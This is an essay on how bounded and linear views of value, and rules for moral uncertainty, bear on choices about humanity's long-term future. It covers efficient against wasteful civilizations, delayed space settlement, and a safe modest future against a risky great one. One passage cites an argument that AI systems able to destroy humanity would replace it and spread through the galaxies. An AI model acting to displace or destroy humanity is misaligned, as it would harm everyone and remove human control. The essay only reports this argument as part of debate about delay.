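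They also cite a preliminary survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Taken literally, this implies a very fat tail. If intensity follows a power law, so that the share of experiences above x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵅ, the chance that the largest is at least twice the second largest is 2⁻ᵅ. A chance of one half requires α = 1, at which the distribution has no finite average. If a thousand experiences instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the largest would be at least twice the second largest only about once in 500 cases.

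However, people have no unit for measuring intensity, so by "twice as intense" they may just mean "much more intense". The survey also doesn't measure value per unit of resource. A mind that feels something ten times as intensely may need ten times as much energy, in which case it would be no more efficient.

Another argument relies less on such reports. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on any one makes the whole future's value low. In their toy model, five independent factors each get a random score between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03 and the median is about 0.009. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, so the median future has only 2% of that future's value.

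But this result depends on multiplying the factors. If we average them instead, the median future scores 0.5 and the one-in-a-thousand future about 0.87, so a typical future scores more than half as much as the exceptional one. Whether goods such as happiness and freedom multiply or partly make up for one another is a disputed moral question.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being unsure whether the tail is fat is enough to make one's expected distribution fat-tailed. That is correct, but how much it matters depends on the scale. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of a star is twice as good as a typical use, and a 10% chance that it is a million times as good. If a typical use counts as 1, the best use is worth about 100,000 on average. Forethought's scale instead sets the best use at 1, which makes a typical use worth 0.45 on average, close to mostly-great.

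The evidence for gaps of fifty to one or more is therefore suggestive at best. The size of the gap affects how much the choice matters, but not which term decides it. A fat tail would make the bounded term matter even less. If the best use of a star were a million times as good as common-sense utopia, both civilizations would lie a million times further along the bounded curve, and *a* would have to be 5 × 10²⁵ times *b*.

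Bounded views can accept the same fat tail, but it affects them less because scale makes up for waste. A hundred star systems run at 1% efficiency produce as much good as one run perfectly, and the wasteful civilization has 10²² star systems.

### Choosing without expected value

In the simplest version of the case, the linear view wins even if the mixture does not add the two terms together, though people who distrust expected value might suspect otherwise.

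If value on the bounded view stops rising at a million star systems, the two civilizations are equally good on that view. MacAskill and colleagues defend a principle they call Dominance, under which one option is more appropriate than another if it is better on some of the views a person takes seriously and equally good on the rest. The efficient civilization meets this condition for anyone who has some credence in the linear view and none in a view that favours the other civilization, however small that credence is and however the person compares the two scales. With g/(g + 1), the case is easier still, since both views favour the efficient civilization.

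Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, people should follow the moral view they find most credible. In its basic form the rule violates Dominance, because someone who finds the exactly indifferent bounded view most credible may pick either civilization. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman fixed this by letting less credible views break ties, and their version selects the efficient civilization.

The rules give different answers if the bounded view slightly favours the wasteful civilization. This could happen because the view gives some value to variety, or because the efficient civilization has a one-in-a-million risk of dying out before it spreads. With that risk, the wasteful civilization is better by about a millionth on the bounded view, and the efficient one is better by 0.49 on the linear view. The mixture then favours the efficient civilization unless a is more than about 490,000 times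 b. Under My Favourite Theory, a person with 51% credence in this bounded view and 49% in the linear view must choose the wasteful civilization.

MacAskill and colleagues think a rule with this kind of result is reckless. In their example, someone can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. She has 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make holding back slightly wrong, and 49% credence that doing harm is much worse, which would make going ahead gravely wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go ahead.

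This objection assumes that we can compare the stakes on different views. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that such comparisons seem arbitrary, because moral theories rarely specify how their units relate to those of rival theories. He still abandons the rule, but for a reason that doesn't depend on such comparisons.

In his example, a person is evenly split between two views and is about to read a new argument. The argument will raise her credence in one of them, say to 60%, but she doesn't know which. If it supports the first view, she will choose between an option worth 5 on that view and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. If it supports the second view, she will face the same choice with the two views' numbers swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the 5-and-1 option either way.

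If the first view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so always taking the lopsided option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the balanced option gives 4. The result is the same if the second view is true. Following the rule therefore gives her a lower expected value than always taking the balanced option, on every view she takes seriously.

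Choices about the galaxies can form a similar pair. If the new argument supports the bounded view, she chooses between the two civilizations, and the efficient one carries the one-in-a-million risk. If it supports the linear view, she chooses between a guaranteed wasteful civilization and a gamble with a 3% chance of the efficient one and a 97% chance of extinction. The gamble is better by 0.005 on the linear view and worse by 0.97 on the bounded view. By following the favoured view each time, she loses about 0.19 in expectation if the linear view is true and about 0.39 if the bounded view is true.

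The new argument also determines which choice she faces, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson constructs a more complicated case without this feature. He also shows that the problem affects other rules that avoid comparing stakes. One is to choose the option most likely to be right. Another is to score options only by their rank on each view. A third is to rescale each view so that the gap between the best and worst available options is always the same. With only two options, all three amount to following the more credible view.

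The rescaling rule would undo saturation completely, because it would stretch the bounded view's difference of a millionth until it counted as much as the linear view's 0.49. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by setting the scale over all possible options instead of the two at hand. Extinction is then among the options, and on the bounded view most of what is at stake is avoiding it. But they then need a way to decide how much each possible option counts, which Gustafsson considers an ad hoc addition.

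My Favourite Theory might not help the bounded view, because credence in bounded views is divided among many possible ceilings. In reply to a similar objection, Gustafsson argues that arbitrary details make a moral theory less plausible, so the disadvantage may be justified.

His argument counts against rules that avoid comparing stakes, but it does not show how to compare them. Very rough comparisons are enough to choose between the two civilizations. If the risk is one in a million, a person can misjudge the ratio of a to b by a factor of a thousand and usually still reach the right verdict. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless, rather than just imprecise, can still appeal to Dominance, but only if no view she takes seriously favours the wasteful civilization.

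### How low the ceiling must be

All the bounded functions so far reach half their ceiling within about one star system's worth of good. A higher ceiling takes more good to approach. The function g/(g + K) reaches half its ceiling at K star systems' worth, and the table shows how the comparison changes with K. To make the rows comparable, each function is scaled so that the best feasible future has a value of 1.

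| Good needed to get half way to the ceiling (K) | Wasteful civilization | Efficient civilization | Difference | Bounded term contributes more if a/b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹¹ | almost 1 | almost 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10²⁰ | 0.505 | 0.990 | 0.485 | about 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.010 | 0.502 | 0.492 | about 1 |
| No ceiling (linear view) | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.490 | – |

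With K at 10¹¹, the bounded term is still saturated. With K at 10²⁴, value has a ceiling, but civilization can't get anywhere near it. The two civilizations are then worth almost exactly what they are worth on the linear view, so credence in such a view belongs in b. A view with K at 10²⁰ falls between the saturated and linear cases. On that view, the wasteful civilization is worth about half as much as the best feasible future, but which of the two we get still matters a great deal.

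What the ceiling applies to matters as much as how high it is. If it applies to the whole universe and other civilizations supply most of the good, the view is linear in practice, so credence in it counts toward b.

This conclusion requires great confidence that the universe is crowded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that we are alone, and values the universe at T/(T + 1), where T is the total good measured in star systems' worth. In a crowded universe with 10³⁰ star systems' worth of good elsewhere, saving the wasteful civilization from extinction adds only about 10⁻⁴⁰. In an empty universe it adds almost 1, which is the maximum. The empty universe therefore accounts for nearly all the expected value of saving the civilization on this view. Since the view is saturated there, its weight belongs mostly in a.

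This hardly matters in a choice between the two civilizations, because the efficient one is better on this view in either universe, but it matters much more in choices about survival.

### The Average View in a crowded universe

A theorem by Tarsney and Thomas explains why the Average View, which has no ceiling in the sense used here, also becomes roughly linear against a large background population. Suppose a choice determines whether a group of N people with total well-being W exists, and a background of Z individuals with average well-being c exists either way. The overall average is then

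c + (W − cN)/(N + Z)

The numerator adds up each person's well-being minus c, which gives the group's value on a critical-level view with level c. If the background is much larger than either of two possible groups, N + Z is almost the same for both, so the numerators determine which group gives the higher average.

To apply the theorem to the two civilizations, suppose the wasteful one contains 10³⁰ people at well-being 100 and the efficient one 10³² people at well-being 50. The efficient civilization has 50 times the total well-being but half the average. On the Average View, the wasteful civilization is better if there is no background population. If there is a background population with average well-being zero, the efficient civilization is better once that population exceeds about 10³⁰ individuals. With a background of 10³⁴ individuals, the efficient civilization raises the overall average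 by 0.495 and the wasteful one by 0.01.

Too few animals have lived on Earth for this. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. A background of 10³⁰ would probably require civilizations elsewhere. The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we can reach, so there is room for them, but Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this larger background.

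The theorem also leaves open which civilization the Average View would favour. If the background consists mostly of small animals with short lives, its average well-being is probably close to zero. If it consists mostly of advanced civilizations, the average could be very high or very low. At an average of 60, everyone in the efficient civilization would be below the critical level, so on the Average View creating it would make the world worse. The view would then be linear in practice but favour the wasteful civilization. The animals, whose average well-being we can roughly guess, are too few to make the Average View linear in this choice. Alien civilizations might be numerous enough, but we know nothing about their well-being.

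Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several egalitarian views and for variable value views, though for variable value views they give no general threshold for how large the background must be. One egalitarian view they examine, geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, does not become additive at all.

A supporter of the Average View could try to ignore the background by averaging only over people whom our actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. Averaging this way can also set people who share the same values against each other. In their example, Alice first chooses whether to create someone with well-being 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or someone with well-being −1, who will live after he chooses. Bob then chooses whether to add three people at 5 or one person at 6.

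If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that person because the past is outside his control, and he adds the one person at 6. Alice's average is then 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob adds the three people at 5 to keep his average up, and Alice's average is 3.5. So she creates the person at −1, the worse life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 together with the three at 5, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

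### The objection to ceilings on our own difference

Some of the bounded views considered here put a low ceiling on the difference our civilization makes. These views are saturated whether or not the universe is crowded. They also ignore value elsewhere, which conflicts with stochastic dominance.

To see the conflict, suppose that a distant region we cannot affect is equally likely to contain no good or 10 star systems' worth. One policy makes our civilization produce 10 star systems' worth in either case, so the universe has an even chance of containing 10 or 20. Another policy makes our civilization produce 20.1 if the region is empty and 0.1 if it is not, so the total is equally likely to be 20.1 or 10.1. The second policy gives at least as good a chance as the first of reaching any given total.

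On the bounded view, however, our civilization's steady ten is worth about 0.91, while the uneven policy is worth only 0.52, the average of 0.95 and 0.09. On this view, the better policy is therefore the one that gives the universe worse prospects, simply because more of the good might come from someone else.

This is a serious objection for people who want the world to go well regardless of who is responsible. It has less force for someone who thinks we are responsible only for our own part of the universe, much as parents might care how they raise their own children and not only how many children are raised well.

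Someone persuaded by the objection should lower her credence in low ceilings, and therefore a. The linear term already leads in the choice between the wasteful and the efficient civilization, so lowering a only increases that lead. The change has more effect when survival competes with improving the future. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are worth a tenth of the linear optimum. A person who starts with b at 0.1 puts survival first. If she halves a twice and leaves b unchanged, b's share of the total rises to about 0.31, and improving the future comes first.

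## Settling space sooner or later

Suppose again that survival is certain, and that two civilizations differ only in when they start. Both settle every star system they can reach and get a tenth of the possible good out of each. One launches its first ships a year after the other, and by then a few of the most distant galaxies have moved out of reach.

### What a year's delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this kind of loss famous in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes our own galaxy, holds about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could sustain 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer human lives, or some 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. Bostrom's more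 cautious estimate, which assumes only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could perhaps move the start of settlement by years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the possible value, all of which would be lost to extinction. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

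His own figures show how small the fraction is. If the stars stay usable for ten billion years, the supercluster could support about 10⁴⁶ lives in all. A year's delay would lose 10³⁶ of them, or one in ten billion.

Christiano's blog post *Astronomical waste* (2013), named after Bostrom's paper, gives the same fraction as an upper bound on the yearly loss. An article on the EA Forum explains the reasoning. The universe has existed for about ten billion years, so we should not expect cosmic processes to destroy its value much faster than one part in ten billion per year.

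The best direct estimate is twice as high. Ord calculates that the region we can affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Its radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by one light year annually, and a sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius. About three of the region's 20 billion galaxies move out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain. The percentages are much the same for ships travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster.

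This estimate assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, stays constant. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports evidence that it may not, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) concludes that the results of DESI, a survey of millions of galaxies, support a real departure from the standard model's expansion history. It also concludes that they do not show that changing dark energy is the cause, because a different law of gravity could produce the same history.

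The loss from delay depends on how space expands from now on. If the expansion stopped accelerating, more galaxies would stay within reach and the loss would be smaller. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, which would set a deadline. But as long as such changes take billions of years, the yearly loss should remain around one part in billions.

Bostrom was also thinking of the energy lost from stars that burn unused before we reach their galaxies. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. If a future civilization could release a reasonable fraction of the rest, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, the lost starlight would hardly matter. It might even wait to use its resources, since computing takes less energy in a colder universe, though critics have questioned that idea.

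Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, treats delay more generally by plotting humanity's value over time as a curve, which a delay shifts to the right. If the end of the curve shifts too, the same history happens later and no value is lost. If something outside our control fixes the end date, a one-year delay gives civilization an extra year at today's level of value and one year fewer at its final level. The loss from that exchange does not grow with the length of the future, but the value of surviving does. A year's delay therefore matters about as much as a one-in-a-million change in the chance of survival if the future lasts a million years at a high plateau, and a one-in-ten-billion change if it lasts ten billion years.

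### The exchange rate between delay and survival

Before weighing delay against survival in the mixture, we can check which term matters more when the choice is only about timing. A civilization that achieves a tenth of the linear optimum has g = 10²¹. On Ord's estimate, a year's delay removes one part in five billion of that, or 2 × 10¹¹ star systems' worth of good. The bounded term falls by about 2 × 10⁻³¹ and the linear term by 2 × 10⁻¹¹. For the bounded term to matter as much, a would have to be 10²⁰ times b. With the slow logarithmic function, a would still have to be about 240 times b.

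The linear term therefore governs this choice, but that doesn't make the choice important, because the term differs very little between the options. Between the wasteful and the efficient civilization, it differed by 0.49, about 25 billion times as much.

If waiting a year also raised the chance of survival slightly, from S to S × (1 + r), waiting would break even when r equals the fraction of the future's value that the delay removes. On the linear view alone, the future is worth 0.1 and the delay reduces that by 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the break-even r is one in five billion. With Christiano's figure, it is one in ten billion.

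With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the steps are:

value of the future without the delay = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

loss from a year's delay = 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻¹²

required rise r = 2 × 10⁻¹² / 0.91 = about 2.2 × 10⁻¹²

That is one in 455 billion, or 91 times smaller than on the linear view alone. The factor is 91 because the linear term supplies only 0.01 of the 0.91. The delay reduces only that part of the future's value, while a better chance of survival protects all of it.

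| Weight on the linear view (b) | Rise that justifies a year's delay, if one part in 10 billion is lost | The same, if one part in 5 billion is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 55 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 910 billion | 1 in 455 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 9.9 trillion | 1 in 5 trillion |

If a person instead scales the two views to match for small amounts of good, the linear term again dominates, and the required rise returns to one in five billion. It cannot be higher, because adding the bounded view makes survival more valuable without making delay noticeably worse. So Bostrom's preference for safety over speed does not depend on a purely linear view. He anticipated this, writing that a similar conclusion holds even if only a significant part of the good adds up across people.

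The mixture can favour far longer delays than he had in mind. Suppose that a precaution would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, but would postpone settlement for 150 billion years, until only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group were left to settle. On the linear view, this would be far worse than settling sooner. In the mixture with b at 0.1, the precaution raises expected value from 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728 to 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. It is just worth taking, provided nothing else goes wrong during the wait, because 55 galaxies are more than enough to saturate the bounded term.

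The weights don't affect the decision when waiting improves the use of resources rather than the chance of survival. The loss from delay and the gain from better use are then both in the linear term, so b multiplies both. As Ord observes, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what civilization achieves in each galaxy by more than one part in five billion. Suppose people spent a thousand years thinking about what to do with the galaxies and as a result got 11% of the possible good out of each star instead of 10%. They would lose one part in five million of their resources but gain a tenth in value, which is half a million times the loss.

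Ord says the same of a one-in-five-billion increase in spacecraft speed. Even a third of that increase would be enough, because the volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

### When a delay changes more than the date

All of this assumes that the same civilization, with the same values, settles space whether it does so sooner or later. A delay could easily change which civilization settles space or what it values, and the delay's effects on the linear term could then be billions of times larger.

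One way is through competition. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, models two groups of the same species racing to settle the universe. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Suppose the leading group would get a tenth of the possible good out of each star and its rival only a hundredth. On the linear view, the leading group's defeat would lose 0.09 of the possible good. If a year's delay increased its chance of losing by even one in 4.5 billion, that risk would outweigh the galaxies lost to the delay. If the group with worse values were ahead, delaying it would be an improvement. An agreement to divide the galaxies would also change the stakes.

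Alien civilizations could have a similar effect. Suppose they start out about a billion light years apart, expand at close to the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first. Our border with a neighbour would then lie about 500 million light years away, and a year's delay would move it half a light year towards us. That removes about one part in 300 million of our territory, roughly 15 times Ord's figure. The loss of value would depend on what the neighbours did with the extra space.

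A delay can also change which values and institutions last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this century may permanently fix how power is distributed and which values guide society, and that postponing such decisions could change how people make them. Among other measures, it suggests a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there.

But a ban needs someone to enforce it, and the enforcer may be hard to remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but, through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity, would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as the government lasted. On the linear view, the 5% loss outweighs the 1% gain.

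In the mixture with b at 0.1, whether the government is worth having depends on what the 5% applies to. If the government only reduces the amount of good that civilization produces, the bounded term stays saturated, so the loss is about 0.0005. The gain from safety is about 0.009, so the government is worth having. If a lack of freedom also makes even a vast civilization 5% worse on the bounded view, the loss is about 0.045 and the government is a mistake.

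Today's debates about delay mostly concern AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) objects that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid strike, which might leave nobody to settle space, better than it fits AI. AI systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilization and spread through the galaxies, so Barnett sees the danger as one of humanity being replaced.

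If AIs replaced humans, much of the choice about survival would become a choice about how to use resources, since even a very wasteful AI civilization of that size would saturate the bounded term. The better option on the linear view would then depend on whether the AIs' lives had value and whether a delay would have a lasting effect on the outcome, which Barnett doubts.

He himself would accept a one-year delay in AI to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people alive today might die whom faster medical progress could have saved. The linear view favors the ten-year delay because, on Ord's figures, it would lose only two billionths of the reachable galaxies, and the one-point cut in risk would gain millions of times more than that.

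Bostrom made an exception for person-affecting views, which give priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On these views, existing people must also live long enough to benefit from space settlement, so speed has to be weighed against safety. A later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines delay from the standpoint of existing people and leaves the impersonal question aside.

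Under the mixture of bounded and linear views, this loss hardly matters, since a billion lives are negligible compared with the good that 10²¹ star systems could provide. Someone who gives weight to a person-affecting view would have to add a third term, which could easily determine whether a ten-year delay was worthwhile.

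## A safe modest future against a gamble on a great one

Many real choices affect both whether civilization survives and how it uses its resources. Strict limits on dangerous technology might make extinction less likely but also keep people in one solar system. Rapid, loosely governed expansion might do the opposite. The bounded term can then favour one option and the linear term the other, with neither difference close to zero, so which option is better may depend on the weight given to each term.

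Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives an example with two options:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Risky option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The person choosing divides her credence equally among three views. The linear view sets no upper or lower limit on value. One bounded view sets both limits. The other sets the same upper limit but no lower one, so a future full of suffering can always get worse.

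The next table gives Forethought's values for four futures. The last two columns add each option's expected value, counting eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future | **Safe option** | **Risky option** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
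| Ceiling only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

On the view with a ceiling and a floor, for instance, the safe option is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 and the risky option is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.6, so the safe option is better by 0.17. On the linear view, the risky option is better by 0.55. On the ceiling-only view, the safe option is better by about 1,000, almost entirely because of the 10% chance of dystopia.

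The 0.0001 stands for a very small number, and replacing it with the simple model's 10⁻²² changes almost nothing. The 0.8 matters more. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 instead, as the function g/(g + 1) implies, the safe option falls to 0.5 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and the risky option, still at 0.6, is better. The two options tie when common-sense utopia is worth 0.61. A bounded view therefore favours caution here only if its ceiling is low enough for one solar system to get well over half way to it.

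### Setting a common scale

To combine the three views, a person must decide how a difference in value on one view compares with a difference on another. Forethought discusses several ways to make the comparison.

The simplest method is to assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on every view. Forethought's values already have this form, so the person only needs to average them. Common-sense utopia then averages 0.53, so it is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. The safe option also averages 0.53, while the risky option averages −333. Forethought therefore finds that the safe option is strongly preferable under this method and the risky one is far worse than extinction.

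Another way is to assume that the distance from the worst feasible future to the best is the same on every view. In the table, that distance is 2 on the linear view and 10,001 on the ceiling-only view. Equalizing the two distances means dividing the ceiling-only values by about 5,000, which shrinks that view's preference for the safe option from 1,000 to 0.2. With the table's numbers, the risky option wins. It also wins if the person instead equalizes the gap between the worst feasible future and extinction.

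The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the similar rule, mentioned earlier, that uses only the best and worst options available in each choice. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that under this rule the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. The rule can also lead people to choose a course of action that is worse than another on every view they hold.

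MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every method of this kind can produce cyclic choices if people apply it one choice at a time. Suppose three equally credible views rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two options are available, equalizing the range gives each view the same influence, so the majority decides. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

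MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to give every view the same variance over all the choices a person might face. Variance measures how widely a view's values spread around their average. They argue that this is the best way to give equally credible views an equal say. Forethought's version uses a fixed set of probabilities for the possible futures, called a prior distribution, and treats one standard deviation, the square root of the variance, as equally important on every view.

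The result depends on the prior. Suppose the best and worst feasible futures each have a probability of 1%, with the rest split evenly between common-sense utopia and extinction. The standard deviation is then about 0.14 on the linear view, 0.42 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 995 on the ceiling-only view. Dividing each view's preference by its standard deviation gives 3.9 in favour of the risky option on the linear view, and 0.4 and 1.0 in favour of the safe option on the bounded views, so the risky option wins. If the best future instead has a probability of 10% and the worst 0.1%, the standard deviation on the ceiling-only view falls to 316, and the safe option wins. Under Forethought's own assumptions, the safe option comes out slightly ahead.

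Forethought's remaining method compares the views in pairs. The linear and ceiling-only views imply the same choice in every trade-off that involves only bads, so it seems natural to say that they assign the same disvalue to the worst feasible future. Forethought supports this by imagining the ceiling being progressively lowered. The ceiling-only view then approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only bads count, and which plausibly assigns the same disvalue to suffering as ordinary utilitarianism does. The two bounded views imply the same choice in every case that involves only good futures, so the gap in value between extinction and the ceiling should be the same on both.

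In the table, the worst future is worth −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the ceiling-only view. To make these two values equal, we multiply all the linear values by 10,000 and leave the bounded values unchanged. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the others. Forethought finds that this method makes the risky option look far better than the safe one.

The next table gives each view's preference under each method, before averaging. Positive numbers favour the risky option.

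| What is equal on every view | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | +0.55 | −0.17 | −1,000 | Safe |
| Worst future to best future | +0.55 | −0.17 | −0.20 | Risky |
| Worst future to extinction | +0.55 | −0.17 | −0.10 | Risky |
| One standard deviation (best future 1%, worst 1%) | +3.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Risky |
| One standard deviation (best future 10%, worst 0.1%) | +1.8 | −0.4 | −3.2 | Safe |
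| Whatever each pair of views agrees on | +5,500 | −0.17 | −1,000 | Risky |

### The same gamble without dystopia

Much of this disagreement comes from the 10% chance of dystopia. If that 10% goes to extinction instead, the risky option offers a 70% chance of eutopia and a 30% chance of extinction, which is worth 0.7 on all three views. It is then better than the safe option by 0.65 on the linear view and worse by only 0.07 on both bounded views.

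The risky option then wins under every method in the table, including the one that fixes the gap between extinction and the best future. That method had favoured the safe option only because the ceiling-only view makes dystopia so bad. So in Forethought's example, the methods differ in how much weight they give to bads, and that weight also depends on how a view adds bads to goods.

With longer odds, the methods give different answers about the upside too. Suppose the risky option has a 30% chance of eutopia and a 70% chance of extinction. It is better than the safe option by 0.25 on the linear view and worse by 0.47 on each bounded view. The method that fixes the gap between extinction and the best future now favours the safe option, while the method that compares the views in pairs still favours the risky one.

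If a person with equal credence in the three views fixes the gap between extinction and the best future, the two options tie when the gamble's chance of eutopia is 53%. If she compares the views in pairs, they tie at 5.02%, barely more than the 5% chance that the safe option offers. When the gamble's chance is between those figures, which option she should choose depends on the scale she uses, even though every future on offer is at least as good as extinction.

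### Weights that depend on the size of the universe

Forethought rejects all three methods that fix endpoints, because they make the linear view's weight depend on the size of the region of the universe that civilization can affect. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that this region was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using such a method would have had to cut the linear view's weight in ordinary choices to less than a billionth of its previous value.

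Suppose people can choose between one well-run star system for certain and an even chance of a thousand, with extinction otherwise. On a bounded view that puts common-sense utopia at 0.8, the certain star system is better by about 0.3. If civilization could never reach more than a thousand star systems, the gamble is better by about 0.5 on the linear view, so giving the two views equal weight favors the gamble. If astronomers then discover a billion times as many reachable stars, the gamble's advantage on the linear view shrinks to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and equal weighting favors the certain star system, although neither option has changed.

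MacAskill made a related point in the comments on MacAskill and finm's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that it is better to work on scenarios in which a near-perfect future is easy to reach, because success there secures the whole optimum. In a fragile scenario, the same effort might raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. MacAskill agreed for scenarios that are easy because people will converge on good values. But he objected that if a scenario is easy only because value is bounded, the comparison assumes that 100% of the optimum is worth the same on a bounded view as on a linear one, which he called "a big mistake" and an artifact of notation.

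The criticism also applies to reading the weights in the simple model as credences. Like the simplest method, the model sets the linear value of the best feasible future at 1. The break-even weight of 0.22 between securing survival and perfecting the future is still correct, but it corresponds to a credence of 22% only on that scale.

Equalizing variance can avoid the problem if the prior describes what a person would believe before learning any cosmology, because new discoveries then leave the scale unchanged. But Forethought notes that such a prior may include worlds where people could create far more value than in ours. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to a future a million times as good as anything possible here. The standard deviation on the linear view is then about 100,000, so our best feasible future is about a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation better than extinction. The linear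 view would have most of its influence in those larger worlds and almost none in this one.

A different weakness of comparing views in pairs is that two views may agree in more than one place. The linear view and the view with a ceiling and a floor both assign 1 to the best feasible future, 0 to extinction and −1 to the worst feasible future. If agreement about these ratios fixes the scale, the two views need no adjustment. But if the person compares them by way of the ceiling-only view, she must multiply the linear values by 10,000.

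In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney recounts that Sepielli once proposed matching theories by such ratios but abandoned the idea because different points of agreement can produce conflicting scales. Tarsney proposes matching theories by their content instead. Suppose someone is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is. If the two theories she is considering give exactly the same account of why pleasure matters and how much, a unit of pleasure can set the scale for both.

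That gives some support to Forethought's comparison of the linear and ceiling-only views, which seem to share an account of suffering. The agreement on 1, 0 and −1, by contrast, looks like a coincidence of the universe's size. But Tarsney also warns that two theories can both count pleasure as good but give it different amounts of value. The table doesn't rule out the same difference for suffering.

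Forethought draws no strong conclusions from its comparison of methods. The two it finds most plausible are equalizing variance and comparing views in pairs. It suggests that under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on either bounded view, so the linear view should have more influence over choices among futures better than extinction. Forethought adds that reasonable methods still give different answers about which option is best.

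### Fanaticism

Giving the linear view more influence increases the danger of fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of enormous value, or a tiny credence in a view that assigns such value, dominates a decision. If we compare the views in pairs, the risky option without dystopia beats the safe one once credence in the linear view exceeds about 0.001%. If common-sense utopia is worth 10⁻²² of the best future on the linear view instead of 0.0001, and the factor of 10,000 rises to 10²² to match, a credence of about 10⁻²³ is enough. Greaves and Ord's result about large populations has the same structure.

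In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a gamble with a slightly better than one in 10²² chance of creating an ideal society around every reachable star, and near-term extinction otherwise. On a linear view, this gamble is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. He called this implication "wild" and thought it was the most serious problem facing classical utilitarianism.

The philosopher Tyler John asked whether MacAskill's objection was only to tiny probabilities. MacAskill said it was not. He also found it problematic to give up common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction.

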